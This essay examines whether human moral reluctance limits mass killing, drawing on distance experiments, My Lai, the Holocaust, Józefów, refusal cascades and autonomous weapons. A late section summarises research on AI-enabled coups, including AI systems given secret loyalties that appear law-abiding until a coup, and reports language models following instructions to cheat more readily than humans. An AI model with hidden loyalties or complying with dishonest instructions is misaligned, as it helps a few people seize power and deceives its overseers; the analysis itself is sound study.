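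Whatever they felt, most students who sat right next to the machine killed more than the minimum of two insects, and the group's average was more than six.

Because chance decided where each student sat, the insect task can show that technology alone changes how people feel about killing, but it can't show how large the effect would be in war. Nobody ordered the students to kill, and the ladybugs posed no threat and had no facial expressions the students could read. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* rightly notes that killing an insect is irreversible, unlike giving a non-lethal shock, but is probably much less distressing than hurting a person. The effect could be larger in war because there is more distress for distance to remove, or smaller because training and a sense of duty may already have reduced that distress.

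Like distance, dehumanisation (treating or perceiving others as lacking human qualities) may loosen restraint, and it could do so even in a killer who stands next to his victim. Webber (2014) designed insect-killing experiments to study dehumanisation, and notes that earlier research had linked it to violence but left doubt about whether one caused the other.

### What drone crews see

Drone crews kill from a safe distance while watching their victims on a screen. If distance numbs people, these crews should suffer less afterwards than soldiers who fight at close range, and on some measures they do. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016) cites a US Air Force study in which 4 per cent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan ran from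 12 to 17 per cent.

But the ground troops had also been in danger of dying, which is enough to explain much of the gap. Pilots of crewed aircraft are a better comparison. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used US military health records to compare them with drone pilots, and found similar rates of mental health diagnoses after adjusting for age, deployments and other differences. Drone operators may also under-report symptoms for fear of losing their jobs. And distress after a killing is a poor measure of reluctance before it, for drone crews as much as for infantry.

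Petras and colleagues had 30 volunteers play a game set in a virtual desert. Half had to shoot soldiers and spare civilians, while the other half only had to spot the soldiers. Every volunteer saw the figures both from about two metres away and from high above. Among those who had to shoot, brain signals of attention and arousal were weaker in the view from above. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, distance had the same effect in both groups on the signal they had expected to reflect moral conflict. Reaction times did not differ between the two views. The volunteers may have been less alert when looking from above, but the experiment did not show that they were less reluctant to shoot.

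Drone crews, however, often see far more of their victims than bomber or artillery crews did. They may follow one man for days, learning when he gets up and whom he visits, and may have to keep the camera on him after the strike to confirm that he is dead. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator in the US Air Force, told GQ in 2013 that he had watched on an infrared screen as a man bled to death and his body cooled to the colour of the ground. Katz and colleagues suggest that long surveillance may change how operators see an enemy as they become aware of his family and routines.

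Milgram's experiments combined seeing a victim with facing one who could look back, object or plead. A drone operator can only see the victim. Accounts from distressed operators do not make clear whether seeing alone restrains anyone, since most describe strikes that went ahead. Physical distance matters less than what the person who decides learns about the victim. A crew thousands of miles away with a good camera may know its victim better than a gunner three miles away does, and an officer who receives only coordinates knows nothing about the victim.

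### One death, a hundred and a hundred thousand

All of this research concerns one victim or a handful, but the argument about catastrophic risk concerns very large numbers. The main difficulty for that argument is that human feeling does not grow with the number of victims. Anders had made the same point about Hiroshima. The American psychologist Paul Slovic has spent much of his career collecting evidence for it, and in a 2007 paper on genocide he called the phenomenon psychic numbing.

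We easily notice the difference between one candle and two, but not between 100 and 101, because we respond more to proportional changes than to absolute ones. Slovic suggests that we respond to deaths in the same way. The table compares three ways in which feeling might increase with the number of deaths, N, if a single death causes a feeling of strength 1. The formulas are illustrations, since nobody has measured such a curve for killing.

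| Deaths | In proportion (N) | Square root (√N) | Logarithm (1 + log₁₀ N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 6 |

If every life has equal value, the column headed "in proportion" is correct. On the logarithmic curve, a hundred thousand deaths feel only twice as bad as a hundred, and one more death after the first hundred thousand adds about 0.000004. Slovic has also suggested that compassion peaks at a single victim and then declines, which would be worse than either curve. In a 2014 paper, Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported that sympathy and donations were already lower for two needy children than for one.

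Slovic's evidence comes from choices about saving lives. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, people considered a clean-water plan that would save 4,500 refugees. They valued the same plan more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

A related finding, the identifiable victim effect, has held up poorly. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars and the chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with about 1,000 participants and found no effect. Another team failed to replicate an influential study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, in which a single identified child had attracted more help than a group.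 A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley did find a tiny overall effect, with a correlation of about 0.05.

These failures undermine the claim that a name and a face reliably move people more than a statistic does, but they do not suggest that people feel in proportion to numbers. People who give the same amount for one girl as for several million children are ignoring the number. That may be sensible, because five dollars buys the same amount of food however many people are hungry.

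Applying findings about donations to killing requires a further inference. A person who cannot bring himself to kill one prisoner does not need to feel a thousand times worse about killing a thousand, because he would refuse to kill the first. Numbing matters for people who have accepted that some deaths are necessary and must decide how many, as commanders and heads of government usually must. If their feelings follow anything like the logarithmic curve, they will feel little difference between a terrible plan and one a thousand times worse. They would have to rely on reasoning to distinguish them, and Slovic concluded that law and institutions are needed where compassion fails.

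Because people cannot grasp the full size of a large killing, human restraint can limit one only by operating many times on a small scale. Suppose a government wants 100,000 people dead. If one official can do it all by giving an order to machines, his reluctance has a strength of 6 on the same logarithmic curve, and the government has to overcome it once. If it needs 1,000 men who will each kill 100 people, each man's reluctance has a strength of only 3, but the government has to overcome it 1,000 times, in people who can see whom they are killing. Numbing is therefore a serious objection to trusting the official's conscience but a much weaker one to the scale premise, which depends on whether enough of the 1,000 men would refuse.

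## How people carried out mass killing, and when refusal stopped it

Governments and armies that wanted to kill large numbers of people have usually found enough men to do it. This counts against the scale premise, the claim that restraint has limited killing because large killings needed many people. Refusals have sometimes stopped soldiers from killing, but mostly when those giving the orders could not replace the people who refused.

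### My Lai and the weakening of restraint

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company landed by helicopter near the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai, expecting to fight a Viet Cong battalion. The soldiers met no resistance and found mostly women, children and old men. Kelman and Hamilton (1989) report in *The My Lai Massacre* that the army claimed to have killed 128 of the enemy and captured three weapons, while unofficial counts of the dead ran as high as 500. Army investigators thought the company was about average for that war.

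Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, had argued since 1973 that explaining such a massacre requires asking what weakened the killers' usual inhibitions, rather than what drove them to kill. He pointed to authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. He doubted that sadism or hatred was a sufficient explanation, since many who helped to murder Europe's Jews seem to have felt no passionate hatred of them.

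Authorisation means that someone with legitimate authority orders, encourages or permits the killing, so the killers feel they have no moral choice to make. Routinisation breaks the work into small, regular steps, so people have few occasions to ask whether it is right. It works best on people far from the victims, such as officials at desks. Dehumanisation, in Kelman's version, removes two things people normally see in one another: identity, meaning that each person is a distinct individual with his own life, and community, meaning that he belongs among people who care about each other.

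The orders at My Lai were vague. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who planned the operation, told his officers that the civilians would have left for market by seven in the morning, and apparently gave no instructions about any who had not. Captain Ernest Medina briefed the company after the funeral of a sergeant killed by a booby trap, and some of the men thought he had told them to kill everyone. Lieutenant William Calley, who was one of them, left Private Paul Meadlo guarding a group of villagers, telling him "you know what to do with" them. He came back about 15 minutes later and asked why they were not dead. Meadlo answered that he hadn't known he was supposed to kill them. The two men then shot the villagers, and Meadlo cried as he fired.

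Calley testified that he had not thought in terms of men, women and children, because "they were all classified the same", as enemy soldiers. That is very close to Kelman's definition of dehumanisation, and Calley's insistence that he had only carried out orders fits authorisation. Routinisation fits less well. Calley called the events "no great deal", but Meadlo wept, and another soldier, Herbert Carter, shot himself in the foot, possibly because he could no longer bear what he was doing.

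The historian Christopher Browning (2024), in *Ordinary Men*, an excerpt from his 1992 book, classes My Lai as "battlefield frenzy", in which soldiers embittered by their losses take revenge. He distinguishes this from "atrocity by policy", such as the Holocaust, in which men kill with calculation because their government has decided on it. Kelman and Hamilton accept that there was rage at My Lai, but they think it mostly resulted from the killing, because it gave the men a way to explain to themselves what they were doing. Each view seems to fit part of the massacre. Some soldiers fired into huts without knowing who was inside, which looks like frenzy, but others gathered villagers at a ditch and shot them there on Calley's orders.

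In *The policy context of torture* (Kelman, 2005), Kelman extended his scheme to torture. He argued that a state creates the conditions for each process: officials justify torture as a defence against some threat, train a profession of torturers, and place the intended victims outside the state's protection. If so, people's reluctance is not a fixed limit, because a government can to some extent produce the willing people it needs.

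Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, thought that people normally keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) lists ways that people who harm others can escape this self-condemnation without giving up their standards. They can give the act a worthy purpose or a harmless name, as when soldiers say "waste" instead of "kill". They can hold a superior or the group responsible, avoid finding out what harm the act did, or degrade and blame the victim. One prison guard took part in 126 executions by gas, but because he only strapped down the prisoners' legs, he could say that he wasn't the executioner.

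In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let volunteers punish other people's mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks. The volunteers chose stronger shocks when they had heard those people described in animal-like terms, and when a group shared responsibility for the choice. The two conditions had a much larger effect together than either had alone. The experiment was far less extreme than a massacre, but the researchers could vary the conditions and compare the results, which is impossible with a past event such as My Lai.

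Bandura also observed that a good functionary feels a strong duty to his superiors, rather than obeying them mindlessly, and feels no duty to the people he harms. Without that duty to his superiors, he would stop working as soon as nobody was watching. Organisers of mass killing have therefore depended on conscientious workers.

### From shooting to gas

Nazi Germany changed how it killed Jews partway through the Holocaust, and one common explanation is that shooting was too hard on the shooters. From June 1941, SS and police units followed the German army into the Soviet Union and shot Jews in ravines and ditches. By their own count, they killed 33,771 people in two days at Babi Yar, outside Kyiv. On 15 August 1941, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, watched a smaller shooting near Minsk. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS general who was with him, said after the war that he had pointed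 out to Himmler how shaken the shooters were and told him they were finished for the rest of their lives.

Himmler then reportedly asked Arthur Nebe, who commanded one of the killing units, to find another method. Nebe's men tried explosives and then engine exhaust on psychiatric patients. By the end of 1941, SS crews were killing people in vans that piped exhaust into a sealed compartment. In 1942, much of the killing moved to camps with gas chambers.

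Bach-Zelewski had good reason to present the SS as suffering, so his account would be weak evidence on its own, but a letter from the time supports it. In May 1942 August Becker, who inspected the gas vans, wrote to his superior in Berlin that some commanders were making their own men unload the bodies, and warned that this could harm the men psychologically. The letter also suggests that the vans had not solved the problem. Otto Ohlendorf, who had commanded another killing unit, testified at Nuremberg that his men disliked the vans for the same reason.

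Strain on the shooters cannot be the whole explanation for the switch to gas, because gassing began before that strain became a problem. Staff of the Nazi "euthanasia" programme had been gassing disabled people and psychiatric patients since 1940, well over a year before Himmler's visit to Minsk. Hitler suspended the main part of that programme in August 1941, which made its experienced staff available, and many of them went on to run the death camps. Gas chambers at a fixed site were also easier to hide and better suited to killing people brought by train from all over Europe. Mass shootings continued even after the gas chambers had been running for well over a year. In November 1943, German units shot about 42,000 Jews in the Lublin district in two days.

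The camps needed very few killers. About 30 Germans ran Treblinka, with perhaps 120 guards, most of whom the SS had recruited from among Soviet prisoners of war. Together they murdered more than 800,000 people. Some of the cruelty may also have made the killing easier for the staff. Bandura repeats Primo Levi's report that a camp commandant, when asked why the Nazis degraded people they were about to kill, said it made the work less distressing for those who operated the gas chambers.

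But people still had to bring the victims to the camps. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, points out that some 75 to 80 per cent of the Holocaust's eventual victims were still alive in mid-March 1942, and that the same share were dead eleven months later. Clearing the ghettos at that speed took thousands of policemen and auxiliaries. Gas had reduced the number of people who killed with their own hands much more than the number who had to take part. Taking part was easier for people who did not do the killing themselves. When prosecutors questioned members of one police battalion decades later, the men still spoke with horror about shooting Jews at close range, but they spoke with detachment about driving them onto trains to Treblinka, saying that they had only been in the cordon.

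The strain was real, and it was probably one reason among several for the change. It influenced how the Nazis killed much more than how many people they killed. That fits poorly with the premise that human restraint limits the scale of killing, but it supports a related worry about technology, that when restraint gets in the way of the organisers of a killing, they look for a method that arouses less of it.

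### Killing out of conviction

Kelman and Bandura both assume that people can kill only after something weakens their moral restraint. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai dispute this in *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They argue that most violence is morally motivated, because the people who commit it feel that they ought to. If so, morality motivates violence more than it restrains it. In their view, people use violence to shape relationships in the way they think is right, for example by avenging an injury to their group, punishing disobedience, or retaliating in kind for a wrong.

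Himmler told SS generals in October 1943 that they had had a moral right and a duty to their people to destroy the Jews, and that they had remained decent while doing so. He also praised them for enduring it, which suggests that he expected the same men to feel both conviction and reluctance. *The Roles of Innate Impulses and Learned Moral Beliefs*, a chapter of the peace researcher Randall Forsberg's *Toward a Theory of Peace*, is consistent with both. Forsberg proposed that children learn to regard all violence as wrong and that their society then teaches them exceptions, so moral beliefs that justify killing mainly weaken a restraint that is already there.

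If Fiske and Rai are right, dehumanisation should matter only for some kinds of violence. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham tested this in five studies (*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, 2017). They distinguished instrumental violence, in which the harm is a means to something else, from moral violence, in which the attacker thinks the victim deserves it. In one study, people who attributed less thought and feeling to Iraqi civilians were more likely to support drone strikes that killed civilians as a side effect, but people who attributed less thought and feeling to terrorists were no more likely to support strikes on terrorists.

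In another scenario, described in Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All*, participants imagined breaking a man's thumbs. Dehumanising language made them more willing to do it for money, but not because he had sold girls into prostitution. In Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them*, the researchers explain that punishment is pointless to the person inflicting it unless the victim can think and feel.

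A 2024 replication by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues succeeded, so the main result looks fairly solid, but the participants were only expressing attitudes or imagining what they would do. The further idea that seeing victims as more human increases moral violence received only weak and inconsistent support. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013) complicates the distinction, because in three studies it found that people who felt more outrage at a criminal also dehumanised him more (correlations of 0.21 to 0.37). The two results are compatible if outrage leads people to see an offender as less human, but seeing him that way does not make them keener to punish him.

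Nazi propaganda seems to have involved both kinds of thinking. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022) traced how propaganda from 1927 to 1945 described the minds of Jews. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists credited Jews with less and less capacity to feel, as Kelman and Bandura would expect. After the mass killing began, they credited Jews with more capacity to plan and intend, as one would a dangerous enemy who deserves punishment.

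Conviction can lead enormous numbers of people to take part in mass killing. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu militias, soldiers and civilians killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. Not all of them acted from conviction, and many of those he interviewed said that other Hutus had pressured them. Still, the killing needed a huge number of people close to their victims, and the organisers found them. Automation would have removed very little restraint there. It would remove more where organisers need people who would take part only reluctantly.

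### Small societies and large ones

*Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) examined whether large states with offices and chains of command kill more indiscriminately than small societies, in which fighters see their enemies up close. Kelman's account of routinisation might suggest that they do. The study used ethnographic, historical and archaeological sources on 73 societies, and scored each society from 1 to 8 by how many age and sex groups of enemies its fighters tended to kill. A society scored 1 if its fighters killed only young men and 8 if they killed everyone, including infants.

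Social complexity, a measure combining population, political centralisation and levels of government, made almost no difference, with an estimated effect of −0.13 points (95 per cent interval −0.83 to 0.58). Societies that expanded by conquest scored about one point higher, but that interval also included zero (−0.21 to 2.20). In 33 of the 73 societies, fighters at least sometimes killed enemies regardless of age or sex, and in only two did they always limit the killing to a single group.

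Some small societies had strict rules about whom warriors could harm. The Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea protected women, children and the wounded. Kapauku warriors, also in New Guinea, were forbidden to injure a woman even while she was attacking them, but they were allowed to kill a very small boy. These rules resemble social restraint, but they did not become consistently stronger or weaker as societies grew.

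The sample was not random, and it excludes wars between nation states from the First World War onwards, which are the most relevant to killing by bureaucracy and machine. The scores also record which people fighters killed, not how many. Basava notes that centralised states can exterminate more people in absolute terms, which need not mean that their morality is more exclusionary. If so, large states have killed more people because they had more capacity to do it, and their members' restraint may have had little effect on the number killed.

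### Those who refused at Józefów

On 13 July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, drove to the Polish village of Józefów. Most were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, and many had worked as dockers or truck drivers. Their orders were to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot the village's other Jews. Browning reconstructed the day from the interrogations of 210 former members.

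Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained the task with tears in his eyes. He told them it might be easier if they remembered the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. He then offered the older men the chance to step out. After a pause, one man did. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve more men then stepped out.

Others dropped out later. Some asked a sergeant for different work, and some loitered near the trucks and tried to look busy. One fired past his victims in the fourth round of shooting and ran into the forest to vomit. By dusk the others had shot about 1,500 people. In *Ordinary Men*, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

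The refusals barely hindered the killing. When the officers realised during the morning that they would not finish before nightfall, they moved one company from its posts around the village to guard the market place, and sent the men who had been guarding it to the forest to shoot. Later they chose willing men for the firing squads and left out known refusers.

Fear of punishment does not explain why so few refused. One lieutenant who told Trapp he would not take part in the killings went home to Hamburg a few months later and was promoted. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion. Defendants in postwar trials said that severe punishment was inevitable for anyone who refused to kill unarmed civilians, but according to Browning, none of them could document a case of it in decades of trials. One man who admitted he had had a choice said he had not wanted his comrades to think he was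 a coward. Two men who refused said it was easier for them because they had businesses at home and did not need a career in the police.

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, argued in 1996 that its members killed willingly because they believed Jews deserved to die. Browning concedes that the interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and that the men did not bring it up. The men's heavy drinking and reluctance to shoot infants suggest that many had to overcome some inhibition. But whether they felt little restraint or overcame a good deal of it makes little difference to the scale premise. Browning knew of no other commander who had made such an offer, and he concluded that it "did not matter".

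### Hugh Thompson and Stanislav Petrov

Some soldiers at My Lai also refused. James Dursi stood still when Calley told him to shoot, and shouted "I can't! I won't!" when Meadlo urged him on. Ronald Grzesik refused an order to finish off the people in the ditch. As at Józefów, others did the shooting, and these refusals are not known to have saved anyone.

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot flying reconnaissance over the hamlet, did save people. When he marked wounded civilians with smoke so that soldiers could treat them, the soldiers killed them. He then landed between the Americans and a group of villagers, and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers. Bandura writes that Thompson and other pilots flew about a dozen people to safety, and that Thompson went back to the ditch and rescued a two-year-old boy. Thompson said he had a son of about the same age.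 His radio complaints also reached Barker, who called Medina, and Medina later claimed to have told Calley that it was "enough for today".

Thompson was better placed than Dursi to stop the killing because he was outside Calley's chain of command, had a radio and machine guns, and could carry people away. Dursi only refused to shoot, and Calley could continue the killing without him, so saving anyone required intervening, as Thompson did.

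The judge at Calley's court-martial, Colonel Reid Kennedy, told the jury that a soldier is "obliged to respond, not as a machine, but as a person". The jury convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. Kennedy's instruction implies that an army can expect its soldiers to be able to refuse. But it is a standard for judging people afterwards, and most of the men around Calley did not meet it on the day of the killings.

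Stanislav Petrov held a post where one man's judgement could matter far more. He was a lieutenant colonel on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, when satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

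Petrov's case is better evidence for having an independent check on a warning than for human moral inhibition. He did not refuse to kill anyone, but judged, correctly, that the evidence of an attack was poor. He later said that he had been far from certain, and a dread of starting a war may have influenced him, but a well-designed machine could also have required confirmation from radar. His conscience is sometimes credited with preventing a nuclear war. However, he could not launch anything himself, and the officers above him might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had passed it on as genuine.

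### When refusal spreads

If an operation needs 20 people, none of them replaceable, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1, all 20 comply only about 12 per cent of the time. Browning's battalion was closer to the opposite case, in which the men are interchangeable. Suppose there are 500 men and 400 are enough to carry out the killing. If 15 per cent refuse, the middle of Browning's range, 425 remain and the killing proceeds. If each man instead refuses independently with probability 0.15, fewer than 400 remain only about once in a thousand times.

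The next table compares these figures with cases where refusals are correlated, keeping each person's average chance of refusing the same. In the correlated version of the first case, the 20 people always make the same decision. In the correlated version of the second, 10 per cent of the men refuse on nine occasions out of ten, but 60 per cent refuse on the tenth, when something about the order or the victims affects them all.

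| Chance that the killing goes ahead | Independent refusals | Correlated refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, all indispensable | 12% | 90% |
| 500 men, of whom 400 are enough | 99.9% | 90% |

When a killing needs every participant, a single refusal can stop it. Victims are then worse off if the participants think alike, because a lone dissenter is less likely. When participants can be replaced, stopping the killing takes a mass refusal, which hardly ever happens unless people influence one another.

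People often refuse after they see someone else refuse. In one of Milgram's experiments, the participant worked alongside two other teachers, both actors, who refused to continue. Only 4 of 40 participants then went on to the highest shock, compared with about two-thirds in the standard version. At Józefów, other men stepped forward to refuse only after one man had done so and Trapp had protected him.

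In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such a process works. In a group of 100 soldiers, one might refuse without anyone going first, another after one refusal, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first refusal would then set off all the others. But if the soldier who needed one earlier refusal needed two instead, only the first soldier would refuse. Two groups whose members are almost equally reluctant can therefore end with 100 refusals or just one.

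On 11 March 1917, in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, soldiers from a training unit of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators and killed dozens of them. The soldiers talked about it that night, and the next morning, led by Sergeant Timofei Kirpichnikov, they refused to go out and shoot again. They killed their commander and went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. By one widely used count, about 10,000 soldiers had mutinied that morning and 67,000 by evening. The tsar abdicated three days later.

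Conscience was part of why the men mutinied, since they had seen whom they were shooting. But once they had mutinied, they faced execution if no one joined them, which gave them a strong reason to recruit others. The government couldn't replace them because the refusal was spreading through the regiments that would have supplied replacements.

In Beijing in 1989, refusal did not spread far enough to stop the killing. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into the city against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. Xu far outranked Kirpichnikov, but he was easier to replace. His superiors removed him, and the army went in under another commander. Soldiers killed at least several hundred people. A court later sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

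On this evidence, the scale premise is wrong about most massacres of people whom the killers had already learned to see as enemies or outsiders. It is more plausible for a ruler who needs an army to act against its own population, and such a ruler has the most to gain from machines. Soldiers may recognise their own families in the crowd, and a refusal that begins in one unit can spread to the rest.

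### Replacing the participants

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) base the main argument of *AI-enabled coups* on the fact that even dictators need military personnel and civil servants. If AI systems could do their work, a small group, or even one person, could take power without persuading many people to help. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could happen even in established democracies. They also worry that someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that an army of machines would appear to obey the law until the day of the coup.

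The danger they describe depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and on how much of the work machines take over. The history of the death camps suggests caution, because although gas chambers needed few operators, the killing still needed thousands of people to find, guard and transport the victims. If machines only fired the weapons, a plotter would still need mechanics, drivers and suppliers, who could refuse. Some of them might be harder to replace than riflemen.

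Machines could still refuse some orders, and whether this would limit killing depends on how often they did. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues (Nature, 2025), compared humans and language models as agents. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying. In some of the experiments, they wrote instructions for a person or a language model to report the number for them. Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, fewer than half of the human agents complied, whereas the language models complied in a clear majority of cases. Explicit rules against cheating in this particular task made the models comply less often, but usually did not stop them altogether.

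In the experiments, people also cheated more when they could leave the details to a machine. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. They did not have to tell the machine to lie, much as Barker could let his officers understand what he wanted without ordering them to kill civilians.

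The study shows that a human agent who is only following instructions may still be a source of restraint, and that replacing him with a machine can remove some of it. The study can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would refuse to kill, because lying about a die is a minor offence and developers put much more effort into training models to refuse to help with violence. Newer models may also behave differently from the ones in the study.

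Machines also differ from people in that copies of the same model, given the same order in the same situation, will tend to decide alike. If each of a thousand copies has a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that they all comply could be close to 99 per cent, compared with about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand people who are each as likely to comply but decide independently. A model that dependably refused would stop every copy at once, which groups of soldiers have rarely managed. But the plotter would then only have to change that model or find another, rather than win over a thousand people.

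## What a machine registers when it kills

The machine premise usually rests on the claim that machines do not register deaths as deaths. Whether that is true of a particular machine depends on what information it receives and how that information affects its next actions. Autonomous weapons are the easier case, because engineers can describe each step of an attack.

### From sensor to strike

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how autonomous weapons generally work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and it strikes when the measurements match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The profile of a military vehicle might be a shape and an infrared signature, while the profile a landmine uses is little more than a weight. The user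 does not choose the particular person or object that triggers the strike, and probably will not know in advance who or what it will be.

In a weapon that uses machine learning, the sensor data might be a camera image, which is a grid of numbers. A classifier, a program trained on many labelled pictures, turns the grid into a score for each category, perhaps 0.83 for "combatant" and 0.17 for "civilian". Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels, and it can become very good at matching them without containing any information about what an explosion does to a person.

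The weapon attacks if the score reaches a threshold that somebody has to choose. Suppose the designers assign a value V to hitting a combatant and a loss L to killing a civilian by mistake, and that a score of 0.83 means an 83 per cent chance that the person is a combatant. An attack on someone with score s is then worth sV − (1 − s)L on average, which is positive when s is greater than L/(V + L). A threshold of 0.9 therefore suits designers who consider a mistaken killing nine times as bad as a correct hit is good, while 0.5 suits designers who give the two equal weight.

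People can therefore give weight to a civilian's death, but they do so before anyone activates the weapon. The weapon itself contains only a number, and it would behave the same way if the designers had chosen 0.9 to save ammunition rather than to protect civilians. The commander can also take civilian deaths into account when choosing where and when to use the weapon. In the ICRC's view the law requires this, since the commander has to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.

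Many attack drones explode on impact and destroy their own sensors, so, like a landmine, they take no further action that a death could change. A gun turret or a reusable drone survives its own shot and could register the result if it can assess damage. Its software might compare images from before and after the shot, looking for fire, a changed shape or a lack of movement. A turret that fires until its target stops moving does register a death in a minimal way, because the death makes it stop firing. But it would also stop firing at a stalled truck or a man frozen in terror, and it would keep firing at a wounded man crawling away, even if the law protected him.

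According to the ICRC, armed forces today typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars or warships, mostly where there are no civilians. It says a human operator watches almost all of these weapons and can intervene, so the operator can register what the weapon does not. The premise that a machine does not register killing as a person would matters most for weapons that attack people, or places where people are, with nobody watching.

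### Twenty combatants and two hundred civilians

Suppose an area holds 20 combatants and 200 civilians, and a weapon's classifier flags 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. If the weapon attacks everyone it flags and every attack kills, 18 combatants and 10 civilians die. More than a third of the dead are civilians, even though the classifier was right about 95 per cent of the civilians, because civilians outnumbered combatants ten to one. With 2,000 civilians in the area, the same weapon would kill 100 of them and still only 18 combatants.

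The weapon attacks a person if their confidence score is at least a set threshold. This rule does not include the number of people the weapon has already killed, so a civilian has the same 5 per cent chance of being attacked whether the weapon has killed no one or 27 people.

A gunner might rely on the same flags but look at each body and stop when he recognises a third dead civilian. If the 28 flagged people come up in random order, he stops on average after about eight attacks (3 × 29/11 = 7.9), having killed roughly five combatants and three civilians. He is no better than the weapon at telling combatants from civilians before he fires, but he kills about 20 fewer people because the deaths affect what he does next. He also leaves about 15 combatants alive, which his commander may consider unacceptable.

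Engineers could give the weapon the same rule, but it would not work as it stands. The weapon classified all 28 people as combatants, so its record shows no civilian deaths and the rule would not make it stop. Counting its mistakes requires information from a source other than the classifier that made them, such as a person who examines the bodies.

A weapon could partly get around this by adding up the chance of error in each attack, if its scores are accurate as probabilities. Eighteen of the 28 flagged people are combatants, so each attack adds an average of 0.36 expected civilian deaths, and the total passes three at the ninth attack. A weapon that stopped there would behave much like the gunner without identifying a dead civilian. However, classifiers are often overconfident in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and an overconfident weapon would stop too late.

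Deaths can also reveal why mistakes are happening. Perhaps all ten of the wrongly flagged civilians are farmers carrying long-handled tools. The gunner may realise this on seeing the first body and spare the other nine. A classifier that no longer learns will flag the next farmer for the same reason, and so will every copy of it in every other weapon. The gunner would not need to pity the farmers to stop shooting them, since wanting to save ammunition would be reason enough. Some of what a machine lacks here is the ability to correct its errors, which is different from conscience and probably easier to build.

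### The Ukrainian test

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Afterwards people sent piloted drones to look at the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

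The evidence for this is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and says that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukrainian policy prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the military did not answer New Scientist's questions, and that officials at a news conference said humans have the final call.

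Even Kokhanovskyy's part in the test is unclear. Niles describes the drones as his, but PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports him as saying that his current company did not take part, though he knows about the project first-hand. Drones without a communications link also leave few operator logs or video recordings to settle the matter.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, nobody registered the deaths when they happened. The drones sent nothing back, so their operators had nothing to watch. People learned of the deaths only later, through the cameras of other drones, too late to affect this attack. The knowledge could still have affected whether they repeated it. Kokhanovskyy described the test as a single trial, but he is not reported to have said that the deaths were the reason. It is also unclear from his account what the rest of the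 ten drones hit. If one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender, there would probably be no record of it.

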